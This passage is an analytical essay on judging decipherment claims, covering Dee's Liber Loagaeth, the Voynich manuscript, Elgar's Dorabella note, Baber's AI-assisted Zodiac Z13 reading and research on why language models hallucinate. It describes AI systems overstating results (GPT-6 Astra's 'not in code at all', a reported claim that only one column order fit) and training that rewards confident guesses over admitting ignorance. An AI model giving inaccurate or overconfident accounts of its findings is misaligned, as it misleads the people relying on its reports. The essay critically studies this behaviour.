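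Newton translated freely, so the wording won't match exactly, and anyone comparing the two texts has to judge how much similarity is enough. Alchemical writers also borrowed heavily from one another, and their works circulated in several languages, so the Latin and the French could resemble each other because both go back to an older text.

The best evidence against a common source would be a detail that Newton shares with only the French version. Suppose the French text and Newton both give seven days for heating the mixture, while every other version of the recipe gives nine. Newton probably got the number from the French text or a close relative of it. It would count against Breen if Newton's Latin included details that are missing from the French but present in an older Latin work, because the older work would then be the better candidate for his source.

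Novelty is harder to establish, because it depends on everything other scholars have noticed. Empty searches can't prove it, since a single old footnote would disprove it. Newton left about a million words on alchemy, much of it copied or translated from other authors. Editors of these papers therefore routinely identify his sources, and one of them could have mentioned this source in passing. The note might be in a printed edition, an unscanned dissertation, or the editor's own files.

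A search that finds nothing should reassure Breen only to the extent that it was likely to find an earlier identification if one existed. Suppose there was a one in two chance before the search that someone had already made the identification. If the search would have found 80 percent of such identifications, finding nothing lowers that chance to one in six. If it would have found only half of them, the chance falls to one in three. For the sketchbook, an online search had practically no chance of finding the curators' result, so failing to find it was no evidence that the question was still open.

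Breen's "seems" is therefore about as strong as the claim should be at this stage. The scholars who edit Newton's alchemical papers are the most likely to know of an earlier identification, and he could ask them. Humphries learned of Zettek and Patterson's work only because his article happened to reach Zettek's inbox.

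## Texts that may contain no message: John Dee's angelic book and the Voynich manuscript

A codebreaker who reports that a text contains no message may be right or may have missed a difficult cipher, just as a search that finds no earlier work on Newton's sources may have missed some. By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reported that there was no message in a book that the Elizabethan mathematician John Dee believed came from angels.

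### John Dee's angelic book

Dee never saw the angels himself. He employed a crystal-gazer, Edward Kelley, who reported what they showed and told him. In March 1583 Kelley began dictating a book, now known as Liber Loagaeth, in what he said was the angels' own language.

Boxer explains in *Fingerprinting Gibberish* that the book was to have 49 leaves, with a grid of 49 rows and 49 columns on each of its 98 pages, for a total of 235,298 entries. At first each entry was a word, which Kelley spelled out in a 21-letter angelic alphabet. This was too slow, so after two rows he began saying the words aloud while Dee wrote them in Roman letters. By the end of the second page, each entry was a single letter. Kelley wrote the other 48 leaves without Dee.

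Breen used GPT-6 Astra to "figure out what is going on" with Dee's angelic book. The model concluded that the book consists almost entirely of nonsense syllables and is not in code. Breen thinks this makes sense because he regards Kelley as "pretty clearly a charlatan".

So a model can look for a solution and report that there is none. But this was a mild test of restraint, because many people already expected the text to be nonsense. The linguist Donald Laycock had long before found the facts compatible with Kelley "pouring out a string of gibberish" in a trance, and a model with access to Laycock's work could repeat his conclusion without analysing the text. The model's answer also can't be checked against a known one, as it could be in an experiment that used a task known to be unsolvable.

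### Repetition, entropy and word structure

Laycock picked out seven words from Kelley's dictation that illustrate the main statistics: *gasmat gasque gasla gasna gasmaphes gasmagel gasnunabe*.

Within the list, all seven words are hapax legomena, meaning that each occurs only once. In the 4,079 words of the first leaf, Boxer counted 2,716 different words, of which 86 percent occur once. In ordinary prose, words like "the" and "and" recur often, so words that occur once make up a much smaller share of the running text.

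The letters are far more predictable than the words. The letter *g* occurs eight times, followed seven times by *a* and once by *e*. The uncertainty about the letter after *g*, in bits, is

−(7/8 × log₂ 7/8 + 1/8 × log₂ 1/8) ≈ 0.54

The letter after *a* varies more. Within a word, it is *s* seven times out of eleven and *t*, *p*, *g* or *b* once each, which gives about 1.7 bits. The conditional entropy of the text is the average of such figures over all the letters, weighted by how often each occurs. The lower the conditional entropy, the easier it is to guess the next letter.

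Word structure concerns how words resemble one another. All seven begin with *gas*, and *gasla* turns into *gasna* with one change.

A simple substitution cipher changes none of these numbers, because it only renames the letters. MEET enciphered as QXXL keeps the same pattern. So if a text's conditional entropy is far from that of every plausible language, the text is not any of those languages in a simple substitution cipher. This is the most secure kind of conclusion we can draw from the statistics.

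Concluding that a text is meaningless is much riskier, because neither repetition nor a lack of it proves that there is no message. "Holy, holy, holy" is meaningful English, and Laycock himself noted that poetry and magical charms contain similar patterns. An Enigma message looks almost random, and any cipher that enciphers the same word differently each time will produce many words that occur only once.

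Boxer takes the 86 percent as a strong sign that the text has no meaning. By itself, the figure is better evidence against an unknown language than against a cipher. But a cipher good enough to hide repeated words would normally even out the letter frequencies too, and in Kelley's text *a* is far more common than any other letter. Together, these facts make it hard to think of a cipher that would turn a continuous message into this text.

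A short message hidden among nonsense, however, would hardly change the averages. If one entry in a hundred carried a letter of a message, the whole book would hold more than 2,300 such letters, over six times as many as Urquhart's two poems. "Not in code at all" rules out such a message, which "almost entirely nonsense" allows for. A fairer report would list the kinds of cipher the model had tested and say whether the same tests could find a message hidden in similar nonsense.

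The cipher historian Nick Pelling disagrees with the general verdict on Dee. In Cipher Mysteries' *John Dee’s Tabula Angelorum Bonorum 49*, he sees a strong case that Dee's angelic writings are cryptographic and wonders why nobody seems to be trying to crack them. He ran one column of a table of angels through a codebreaking program in various ways and found nothing, but did not take that as proof that no message was there.

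### Whether Kelley grew lazy

The model also compared the repetition in the book with Dee's diary. According to Breen, it concluded that Kelley became increasingly lazy after a specific date and repeated himself more.

A count can show that repetition increased, but dating the increase also requires knowing when Kelley wrote each part. Breen recommends a transcription of Sloane MS 3189, the British Library manuscript with the 48 leaves Kelley wrote alone. Dee's diary might record when Kelley worked on these leaves or handed them over, but Dee did not watch him write them.

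Laziness is a claim about motive, and other explanations fit the same count. The method of composition changed at least twice in the first two pages. A row of single letters must also contain more repetition than a row of words, because there are only 21 letters. Kelley may have been in a hurry, or may have thought that angelic speech should be repetitive, like a prayer. If Laycock was right about the trance, Kelley may not have chosen how much effort to make.

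The match with the diary also depends on how the model chose the date. If Dee recorded something notable every four days, any change in the text would fall within two days of a notable entry. A better test would fix one measure of repetition in advance, find the largest jump between successive pages, and shuffle the pages a thousand times to see how often a jump that large appears by chance. If it rarely did, that would show that something changed. Calling the cause laziness would still be an overreach, though the word may be Breen's rather than the model's.

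### The Voynich manuscript

The best-known text of this kind is the Voynich manuscript, a book of about 240 pages with some 38,000 words in a script that appears nowhere else. Live Science's *Undeciphered Voynich manuscript may have been bound out of order, study finds* reports that carbon dating places the parchment in the early 15th century and that the pictures show plants, people and astrological symbols. It also reports that the bookseller Wilfrid Voynich bought the manuscript in 1912 and that it has been at Yale since 1969.

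*Not Deciphering The Voynich Manuscript* (rba, 2026), posted on the discussion site LessWrong on 11 October 2026, argues that the book is "a completely meaningless fabrication". The author gathered photographs of all the pages and compared the book to Piltdown Man, a fake human ancestor assembled from human and orangutan bones. The post admits that the evidence falls short of modern standards for proving fraud.

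No test of parchment or ink can show that words have no meaning, whereas anatomists could show that the Piltdown bones came from different species. rba also calls the book an extended medieval doodle, which is a different theory from a hoax, because a person can doodle without meaning to deceive anyone.

People who believed the Voynich manuscript contained a real message used to reply that its text is too orderly to be nonsense. Gaskell and Bowern tested this in *Gibberish after all?* by asking 42 volunteers, most of them Yale students, to write up to three pages of gibberish that should look like a real language to a stranger. They compared these samples with 75 meaningful texts and five versions of the Voynich text on 42 measures. On every measure, gibberish could pass for meaningful text. The Voynich text plausibly resembled gibberish on 41 measures and meaningful text on 38. A classifier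 put all five versions closer to gibberish, though with low confidence.

The volunteers produced some of this order by habit. One labelled a drawing "pitshol" and then used the word repeatedly in the surrounding text, much as an author writing about a real plant would. Others noticed that they had written several long words in a row and switched to short ones. Gaskell and Bowern conclude that proving the manuscript meaningful requires showing that it is less random than nonsense written by people, not just less random than dice rolls.

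This removes an argument for a message but doesn't show that there is none. In a companion paper, *Enciphered after all?*, Bowern and Gaskell found that word-level measures are also compatible with some types of cipher. Schneier on Security's *Substitution Cipher Based on The Voynich Manuscript* (2025) reports a worked example, the Naibbe cipher. A scribe could have used it by hand with 15th-century materials to turn ordinary Latin or Italian into text that shares many of the manuscript's statistics.

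In *A Glyph Is Not a Letter, a Token Is Not a Word*, Rozanova and Temerev (2026) measured the conditional entropy of the Voynich manuscript at 2.7 bits, compared with about 3.5 for Latin, Italian and English. This is equivalent to choosing the next character from six or seven equally likely options, rather than about eleven. The difference rules out a simple substitution cipher of the texts they tested. They also found that knowing one word removes less than 1 percent of the uncertainty about the next, compared with 2 to 10 percent in their comparison texts.

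Rozanova and Temerev then applied the same measures to a published cipher that imitates the manuscript and to a program that generates text by copying and altering its own earlier words. Both reproduced the low entropy and the weak word order, although the cipher carries a message and the program's output does not. Neither matched the manuscript's vocabulary, in which 70 percent of the different words occur only once, compared with 41 and about 60 percent in the imitations. They do not claim that the manuscript lacks meaning, and their results do not support that conclusion.

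*A Generative Grammar Underlying the Voynich Manuscript, the Pastiche Hypothesis* (2026) draws on evidence from large language models to argue that the book is an imitation of technical and symbolic works, neither natural language nor gibberish. One argument is that the text is too regular for a purely random process. But the volunteers' nonsense wasn't purely random either, so this regularity can't show whether the text is a planned imitation or words that a scribe made up along the way.

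Words in the Voynich manuscript cluster across whole pages and sections, which is the hardest feature to explain under either the hoax theory or the cipher theory. Gaskell and Bowern call this clustering a serious challenge to the hoax theory, but their samples were too short to test it. A contributor to the forum thread *This Famous Medieval Book May Be a Hoax* considers it the biggest unsolved problem for the cipher theory. Any measurement of the clustering depends on which pages are next to each other.

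### Pages in the wrong order

Medieval bookmakers usually made a booklet by folding several sheets of parchment in half and nesting them. In 2026, the medievalist Lisa Fagin Davis and the information scientist Colin Layfield argued that the makers of the Voynich manuscript intended its folded sheets to be stacked one after another, and that someone later nested them by mistake. In a nest of five sheets, sixteen pages separate the two inner pages of the outermost sheet.

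*No Wonder We Can't Read the Voynich Manuscript* (Lee, 2026) describes the method, latent semantic analysis. It scores two pages as similar if they use words that tend to occur together across the book, so it works on a text nobody can read. The two inner pages of a sheet often scored as very similar even with many pages bound between them. Some drawings also run into the fold and continue on the other half of the sheet. In the forum thread *Bifolio as a functional unit?*, Davis wrote that the textual pattern is strong in the bathing and star sections but absent from the herbal section.

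Pages with similar vocabulary do not necessarily share a subject. A scribe who invented words by adapting those in front of him would also make the two inner pages of an open sheet resemble each other. The finding is therefore evidence about how people made the book, and it fits a meaningful text and a meaningless one equally well.

Timm (2026), in *The Singulion and the Sequence*, separates the claim about single sheets from the further claim that maximising similarity between neighbouring pages can recover their original order. The second claim needs more support, because ten sheets can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders and one of them will score highest even if the scores are unrelated to the true order. Layfield told Lee that he and Davis cannot comment on the accuracy of most of the reordered pages because they cannot read them. Layfield did find it telling that one page with an enlarged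 first character may belong at the start of a section.

Davis says that all research relying on the present page order needs another look. That includes studies of how words cluster from page to page. A wrong page order hardly affects the conditional entropy, or Rozanova and Temerev's test of word order, which compares neighbouring words within a line. It would matter to a codebreaker if the key continued from one page to the next, because each misplaced sheet would interrupt the key.

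Lee goes too far in suggesting that the misbinding is probably why the manuscript makes so little sense. An average page has about 160 words, and its lines are still in order. A solver with the right method should be able to read some of a page even if the surrounding pages are out of order.

### An AI claim to have found Hebrew

In January 2018 Slashdot's *AI May Have Finally Decoded the Mysterious 'Voynich Manuscript'* passed on a report that Canadian researchers had taken "a huge step forward" with the help of artificial intelligence. The researchers, Greg Kondrak and Bradley Hauer, had written an algorithm that suggests a source language for an enciphered text, and it ranked Hebrew first for the manuscript. They also proposed that the manuscript's words might be anagrams.

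Specialists were unconvinced. *Voynich manuscript mystery ai decoded debunked*, a copy of a report from The Verge, gives two of the objections. The algorithm had learned from modern languages, but Davis pointed out that 15th-century Hebrew would have had quite different grammar, spelling and vocabulary, especially in a scientific book. The algorithm also ranked the languages without estimating how likely any of them was, so some language would come first even if the text were nonsense.

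Anagrams give the solver a lot of freedom. If a scribe put the letters of every word in alphabetical order, OPST could stand for OPTS, POST, POTS, SPOT, STOP or TOPS. A sentence of ten such words would have over 60 million possible readings, and a solver who picks the most sensible one is partly writing the sentence. Cipher Mysteries (2018) also drew attention to the choices behind the transcription that Kondrak and Hauer used. Transcribers must decide which marks are separate letters, and a different decision changes the words to be unscrambled.

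Because of this earlier result, Rozanova and Temerev included Hebrew among the languages they tested when they tried to match groups of Voynich characters to letters. They found no reading in any of the languages. This failure counts against a fairly direct encipherment of Hebrew, but the method does not test for anagrams. The same method failed on the cipher that imitates the manuscript, so its failure on the manuscript itself cannot show that there is no message.

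Claims to have decrypted the Voynich manuscript now take very little work to produce. In the forum thread *A Morphemic Decryption of the Voynich Manuscript*, a user posted, as a joke, an AI-generated research paper with references that claims to decrypt the book. The user reports spending two minutes on the prompt.

### Near-certainty without a reading

In 1897 the composer Edward Elgar sent his acquaintance Dora Penny a note of 87 curly symbols, now called the Dorabella cryptogram. It looks like a simple substitution cipher, but it has no generally accepted solution, and some people think it is a hoax.

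In *Artificial neural network for hoax cryptogram identification*, Foxon trained a small neural network to help decide whether a cryptogram is a hoax. Such a tool would be useful because codebreakers can be wrong about hoaxes. In 2019 a researcher thought the Zodiac killer's 340-character message might be fake, but others deciphered it the following year.

The network learned from 10,000 passages of Wikipedia and 10,000 strings of random letters, all 87 characters long. It used fifteen statistics, including entropy, the number of different letters, and how often pairs and triplets recur. It classified 99.8 percent of the test texts correctly and gave the Dorabella cryptogram a 0.9996 probability of being meaningful English.

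That number comes from comparing English only with random letters. The English passages contained about 20 different letters on average, the random strings about 25, and Elgar's note has 20 different symbols. But someone doodling with favourite squiggles might also use about 20 of them, some much more than others. Foxon says the note could be non-random gibberish, another type of cipher, or enciphered shorthand.

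Suppose a text is equally likely to be English, random symbols or a doodle, and the network would classify half of all doodles as English. If it classifies the text as English, the probability that the text is English rises from one in three to only about two in three. Misclassifying doodles would not lower the network's accuracy on its own test texts, because none of them was a doodle.

The note is three times as long as the 28-letter unicity distance for simple substitution, so if it were ordinary English in that cipher, a good codebreaking program should find one clear reading. Foxon acknowledges that even the best current programs have found nothing convincing. Their failure is evidence against the explanation that the network rated as almost certain, though Elgar's spelling or a private abbreviation could also explain the failure.

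Foxon recommends training future networks on more than two kinds of text. One missing kind is nonsense invented by people, which Gaskell and Bowern collected from volunteers. For Elgar's note, volunteers would have to write the nonsense in squiggles instead of Latin letters.

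## The Zodiac killer's 13-character cipher

The Zodiac, an unidentified man who murdered five people around San Francisco in 1968 and 1969, left a cipher of only 13 characters. That is much shorter than Elgar's note and less than half the unicity distance for simple substitution. In late 2025 an amateur investigator announced that he had found a name in the cipher with the help of AI.

### The letter and the accusation

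The killer sent the cipher to the San Francisco Chronicle on 20 April 1970. His letter asked whether anyone had cracked his last cipher, and continued "My name is", followed by a line of letters and symbols. A reader typed them out in a comment under Schneier's *Zodiac Cipher Cracked* (2011):

A E N ⊕ 8 K 8 M 8 ⊥ N A M

Here ⊕ is the crosshair that the Zodiac used as a signature, 8 is a circled 8, and ⊥ looks like an upside-down T.

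There was some reason to expect the cipher to contain the killer's real name. According to Zodiac Ciphers, the San Francisco Examiner had published a challenge from the American Cryptogram Association in October 1969 for him to put his name in a cipher. But he had already promised that an earlier cipher would reveal his identity, and when codebreakers solved it, they found he had written that he would not give his name.

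The investigator is Alex Baber, a self-taught codebreaker from West Virginia. Goffard (2025) reported in the Los Angeles Times article *An amateur codebreaker may have just solved the Black Dahlia and Zodiac* that Baber reads the cipher as MARVIN MERRILL. The name was an alias of Marvin Margolis, who had lived for 12 days with Elizabeth Short, the victim in the Black Dahlia murder of 1947. Baber accuses Margolis of her murder and the Zodiac murders.

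Margolis died in 1993 and cannot answer the accusation, which is unproven. According to a Los Angeles police report, officers interviewed him about Short's death and cleared him. Goffard adds that the report gives no details of his alibi and that other evidence shows he remained a suspect afterwards. His son has told reporters he does not believe his father did it.

### What the AI did

Goffard reports that Baber used AI to generate 71 million possible 13-letter names, then compared them with military, marriage and census records and with witness descriptions of the killer. Baber says this took nine months of 18- to 20-hour days. Fox News describes the software as proprietary and reports that it flagged a connection.

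The Decipherist complained in a hostile article of 9 February 2026, *A Forensic Teardown of the Baber-Margolis Theory*, that Baber had not disclosed his AI tools, their settings or his filters. The former government codebreakers who reviewed his solution have since published a notebook of code. According to fullbyte's *Zodiac Z13*, the notebook builds its own lists from public sources, so it documents the reviewers' test, not what Baber's AI did.

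A short program can generate the names by joining every first name on one list to every surname on another and keeping the results with 13 letters, so this step would not have required a capable model.

Baber writes the cipher in a grid of seven columns, which can be arranged in 5,040 orders. The most important statement attributed to the AI is that only one of these orders gave a probable name. Oranchak, who had helped to break an earlier Zodiac cipher, reports Baber's account of this statement in a video examining the method, transcribed in FindTube's *Zodiac and Black Dahlia SOLVED! By Sherlock or Charlatan?*.

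### From 13 characters to Marvin Merrill

Baber writes the first six characters in one row and the other seven backwards beneath them, with a blank to fill the gap:

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | A | E | N | ⊕ | 8 | K | – |
| Second row | M | A | N | ⊥ | 8 | M | 8 |

He then rearranges the columns and replaces each symbol with a letter:

| Column | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
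|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | N | ⊕ | 8 | – | E | A | K |
| Reading | M | A | R | – | V | I | N |
| Second row | N | ⊥ | 8 | 8 | A | M | M |
| Reading | M | E | R | R | I | L | L |

The replacements are consistent. Every N becomes M, every 8 becomes R, and no two symbols share a letter.

Hodel (2026), in *Z13 Reality Check*, objects that the name breaks the cipher's pattern of repeats. The first and twelfth characters are both A, for example, while the name has M and L in those places. The objection is correct for a simple substitution, but it misses Baber's solution, because he moves the characters before replacing them. (Steve Hodel has his own suspect for both cases.)

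The problem is that the same method can produce many other names. One of Oranchak's examples is Michael Latham. Rearranging the columns in the order 1, 6, 7, 4, 3, 5, 2 gives the rows A K – ⊕ N 8 E and M M 8 ⊥ N 8 A. Replacing A with M, K with I, ⊕ with C, N with H, 8 with A, M with L and ⊥ with T, and leaving E unchanged, turns these rows into MICHAE and LLATHAM.

More than one column order produces Merrill's name. Columns 5 and 7 are adjacent in Baber's arrangement, and both have an 8 in the second row. Column 7 has only a blank above its 8, so swapping the two columns leaves the text unchanged. If the AI's answer was that exactly one order worked, that answer was wrong even for Baber's own suspect.

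### How many names fit by chance

The cipher has eight different symbols. One occurs three times (8), three occur twice (A, N and M), and four occur once. A name fits without rearrangement if its letters repeat in exactly the same places.

Some letters are much more common in names than others, so a fair approximation is to treat a name as 13 random draws from 15 equally common letters. There are 15¹³, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵, such strings. In a string that fits the cipher's pattern, the eight symbols stand for eight different letters, so 15 × 14 × 13 × … × 8, or about 259 million, strings fit. By this estimate, about one name in 7.5 million fits the pattern.

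Baber's columns can be arranged in 5,040 orders. In 1,440 of these, columns 5 and 7 are adjacent, and each of those orders gives the same text as one other. That leaves 4,320 different patterns. A name can fit at most one of them, so about one name in 1,700 (4,320 / 7.5 million) fits some order.

By Oranchak's count, the 13 characters can be rearranged without a grid in about 130 million ways. Many of these arrangements have the same pattern of repeats and differ only in which symbols are used where. Exchanging every A with every N, for instance, leaves the pattern unchanged. Dividing by the 6 ways to exchange the three symbols that appear twice and the 24 ways to exchange the four that appear once leaves about 900,000 patterns.

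| Permitted steps | Share of 13-letter names that fit | Expected among 71 million |
|---|---|---|
| Replace symbols only | 1 in 7.5 million | 9 |
| Reorder Baber's columns, then replace | 1 in 1,700 | 41,000 |
| Rearrange in any way, then replace | 1 in 8 | 8.5 million |

Real names are not random strings, so these figures could easily be several times too high or too low. As a rough check, Oranchak has used Baber's steps to find close to 80,000 different names. Oranchak's rules seem slightly looser, since one of his examples, Joseph Johnson, needs two symbols for S. The Zodiac's earlier ciphers used several symbols for one letter, and allowing this here would make about ten times as many names fit.

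Adding a second layer of encryption raises the expected number of matches from nine to tens of thousands, as the table shows. This makes the appearance of the suspect's name less remarkable, not more remarkable as Baber argues.

### From thousands of names to one

In an interview clip in Oranchak's video, Baber says that he first removed 94 percent of the 71 million names because they did not belong to real people. The list then shrank to a little over 7,000, to 184, to 35, to 14 and finally to one. (Goffard gives 185 in place of 184.)

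The first cut would leave about 4.3 million names, of which some 2,500 should fit Baber's grid by chance. It is unclear when he tested names against the cipher, but the cipher alone could not have narrowed the list much below 2,500. Records and witness descriptions eliminated the rest. A long enough series of filters will nearly always reduce a list to one name, so one could have remained even if the killer's name had never been on the list.

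Each filter also depends on a choice that the cipher does not determine. Requiring a name to appear in public records excludes people whose records are missing and names that are misspelled, although the Zodiac's letters are full of misspellings. Requiring the name to be the killer's own rules out a joke or an attempt to frame someone. Baber removed people he considered too tall, too short or of the wrong race, which meant deciding how far to trust witnesses. His reviewers rejected surnames if fewer than 10 percent of the people who had them identified as white, and a different cut-off could leave a different candidate.

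The choice of grid gives solvers more freedom. Oranchak lists eight similar layouts, including some with the blank elsewhere and some that discard one or all of the circled 8s. Zodiac Revisited's *My Name Is Cipher Solution* treats the circled 8s as dividers that split the message into four parts. The message may not contain a name at all, and Oranchak's alternative readings include "My name is known by nobody".

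### The keyword ELIZABETH

Patrick Henry, one of the reviewers, found that the column order 3, 4, 5, 7, 2, 1, 6 can be derived from the name of the Black Dahlia victim, which he considered a striking confirmation. Removing the first E and the Z from ELIZABETH leaves LIABETH. Numbering those letters from 1 to 7 and then putting them in alphabetical order (A, B, E, H, I, L, T) gives the column order.

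There are 36 ways to drop two letters from a nine-letter word, and two column orders give Marvin Merrill. So an unrelated nine-letter word has roughly a 72 in 5,040 chance of working, or one in 70. A match would be mildly surprising if Henry had named the word and the letters to drop in advance. But he looked for a word after seeing the order, and many other words would have seemed meaningful. If he had dropped the second E instead of the first, the order would have been wrong.

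Oranchak found thousands of other keywords, including ROBINSON, if its second O is dropped, and ON A DESK, which works with all its letters. ON A DESK could allude to a poem written on a desk, a clue in the murder of Cheri Jo Bates, whom some people consider a Zodiac victim.

The reviewers also tried to derive the letter replacements from Bates's first names. They matched six of the eight symbols, but for three of those they first had to turn the symbol into a letter. They turned the circled 8 into a B, partly because Baber says Margolis owned a bayonet of a type that carries the symbol. Oranchak counts at least 2,880 combinations of such guesses and ways of writing the keyword, and the reviewers tested two of them.

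### Experts for and against

Henry, Ed Giorgio and Rich Wisniewski, all formerly of the US National Security Agency (NSA), endorsed the solution. Giorgio, who had been the agency's chief codemaker and its chief codebreaker, told Goffard that the probability of any other solution being correct was "orders of magnitude smaller". Two retired Los Angeles homicide detectives, Rick Jackson and Mitzi Roberts, support the wider case against Margolis.

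Most of the codebreakers Oranchak consulted rejected the solution. Schmeh called it indistinguishable from coincidence. Lasry saw no value in any decryption of so short a text. Bill Briere, a former US government codebreaker, found it entirely unconvincing and pointed out that other systems and keys can each point to a different suspect. A former FBI codebreaker said his own database tests confirmed that hundreds or thousands of names fit the cipher.

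Tomokiyo was gentler. He agreed that the reviewers' techniques could be applied to the cipher and that they had found an impressive chain of coincidences, but he still considered the name one of many possible solutions. He suggested looking for Giorgio's own name using the same scheme. Baber had told Oranchak that Schneier confirmed the solution, but Schneier told Oranchak that he had warned Baber about the same flaws Oranchak found.

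Giorgio's credentials deserve weight, but the 13 characters cannot justify his confidence. Although reviewers can confirm that Baber's steps produce the name, this does not show that the Zodiac used them. The reviewers' notebook also examines how surprising the solution is under assumptions drawn from the solution itself, ones that "it suggests we should have used all along".

### Evidence from outside the cipher

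The supporters' best reply is that the name should be judged together with the other evidence. Thousands of names may fit, they argue, but only one belongs to a man whom police had suspected in another notorious murder and whose key contains that victim's name. Oranchak quotes a supporter as saying "you have to take all three as a package". The third item is the encryption method.

This could be a good argument, because an ambiguous cipher can still help identify someone if independent evidence has already narrowed the field. Police suspected Margolis in 1947, long before anyone tried to read his alias in the cipher, so Baber could not have invented that suspicion.

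The value of the match depends on whether Baber chose the grid or the name first. If he had settled on the grid before considering any suspect, and then tested only the name Marvin Merrill, the odds of a chance match would have been about one in 1,700. If he had tested 1,700 names of suspects in famous murders, he should have expected about one chance match. But if he had started with Marvin Merrill and looked for a suitable rearrangement, the odds of finding one would have been about one in eight, and he could then have presented whichever rearrangement looked neatest.

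The surviving evidence does not settle the order, but it gives reasons for doubt. Oranchak says that Baber was interested in Margolis as early as 2019 and was clipping newspaper articles about him in 2021. Goffard reports that Baber had devoted himself since 2021 to proving a link between the two cases. Hodel, in *The Historical Record*, says Baber asked him in 2022 for copies of his publications, which also argue for a single killer. However, StationLM's *Killer In The Code*, a machine summary of a podcast about the claim, says Baber was pursuing a different Zodiac suspect until 2022.

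If Baber was already looking for a Black Dahlia connection when he chose among the last candidates, that connection was one of his filters and cannot also count as confirmation. Dated records of the lists, filters and AI sessions would show whether he was looking for it at that stage. His interest in Margolis does not prove that he forced the name into the cipher.

Baber gathered much of the other evidence after he had the name. He approached Margolis's son, who showed him a sketch of a woman, titled "Elizabeth," that Margolis had drawn in 1992. Baber's team sees Short's injuries in the sketch and the word ZODIAC hidden in the shading. But photographs of Short's body had been public since the mid-1980s, so Margolis could have drawn the injuries without seeing the body himself. Baber also used AI to find an old advertisement for a Zodiac Motel, which he believes was the scene of Short's murder.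 The advertisement shows that the motel existed, but not that Short or Margolis went there.

Baber then read the Zodiac's 32-character cipher as directions to Short's grave. He admits he approached it "from a biased point of view", looking for a connection to her. His reviewers were more cautious this time. *Review of Baber's Z32 proposed solution* (coder1987, 2026) quotes a Daily Mail report in which Giorgio called the finding plausible but said it lacked cryptographic evidence.

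### The person's part and the model's

The documented human contribution to the overreach is much larger than the AI's. Baber assumed that the cipher contained a real name, accepted the filters and called the result "irrefutable". At other times he has said that he treated the solution as an investigative tool and never as evidence, which would be reasonable because a weak match can suggest whom to investigate. The reviewers added the keywords, and Giorgio said he would vote to convict.

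The model's known contributions are a long list of names, a search through records and the reported statement that one column order gave a probable name. That statement is an overreach if the model's output used those words. But Baber may have shortened it or told the model which names to treat as probable. Without a log, nobody can tell whether the model ignored the other names or was instructed to discard them.

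Press reports can leave out the person who used the AI. The headline of one Hungarian news article, *Az AI megfejtette, ki volt a Zodiákus gyilkos* (Králl, 2026), translates as "AI has worked out who the Zodiac killer was."

### The March Impromptu

People can also force a solution without any documented help from AI. The Decipherist's *March Impromptu Solved* (2026) appeared on 30 January, ten days before the same author's attack on Baber. It concerns a page of piano music with added runes and German phrases, which supposedly shows where Nazis hid diamonds and gold in Bavaria in 1945. The write-up describes its method as independent cryptanalysis and does not mention AI, so it isn't evidence of how AI models behave.

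The author reads each rune's height on the musical staff as a digit. The first phrase gives 1, 4, 2 and 9, which the author combines into 1,429 metres. Starting from a statue in the town of Mittenwald, the route runs north, north, east, east and north. It then turns back for a final 3,187 metres and ends near a military compound.

The first and fifth phrases have the same four digits. The Decipherist puts the chance of this at one in 6,561, which is right for those two phrases if all nine heights are equally likely. But any two phrases of equal length could have matched, and the chance of at least one such match is about one in 550. The repetition may still be deliberate, but it does not show that the digits are distances.

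The author also chose the directions. Four compass points for each of the first five legs give 1,024 possible routes. The last leg is the most doubtful. The author reverses its digits, which are 7, 8, 1, 3 in the document, because of a symbol in the fifth phrase. The write-up describes the leg's direction as the reverse of northeast, which would be a bearing of 225 degrees, but the calculation uses about 200. At 225 degrees, the route would end about 1.4 kilometres from the published spot and more than a kilometre from the centre of the compound.

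The Decipherist publishes confidence levels and asks readers to find mistakes, but the levels are inconsistent. The author is 55 to 70 percent confident that the final location is within 500 metres of the target, but only 40 to 55 percent confident in the reversal that produces the last leg. Without that leg, the route stops about three kilometres away in the mountains.

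## Experiments on how models behave when a task resists solution

The Zodiac case can't show how much of the overreach came from the AI, because Baber assumed from the start that the cipher hid a real name. Researchers can isolate the model's part by giving it a task that has no honest solution, leaving it to work alone, and counting how often it reports success anyway. Most experiments of this kind use computer code, mathematics or general knowledge, so they provide only indirect evidence about AI-assisted historical research.

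### Why training may reward a guess

AI companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate an enormous body of text. In post-training, the company adjusts it, often by rewarding answers that score well. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that both stages encourage confident errors. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

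Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from the others. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Historical records are full of such facts, like who witnessed a will or what day a ship left port.

They also work through an artificial case about decryption. Suppose the training text contains many questions of the form "What is the decryption of this message?", each followed by the right answer, and nobody can break the cipher without the key. A model that imitates this text will learn that such questions get answers, but not how to find them. It will give a wrong decryption with a probability of at least

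1 − β − 2/(M − 1) − δ

Here β measures how well the model can break the cipher, M is the number of possible messages, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. With a thousand possible messages and both β and δ at zero, the model is wrong at least 99.8 percent of the time. Real text also includes people admitting that they can't read a cipher, so an actual model should be wrong less often.

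Post-training could correct the habit, but most of the usual tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer with factual errors.

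If a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model scores higher by guessing. When its best candidate for the author of an anonymous pamphlet has a 10 percent chance of being right, naming him earns 0.1 points on average. Over a hundred such questions, a model that always guesses scores about ten points and makes about ninety false attributions, while one that always answers "I don't know" makes none but ranks last with zero points.

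Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than a certain amount confident, and deducting points for errors. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50 percent gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90 percent gives a penalty of 9:

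| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

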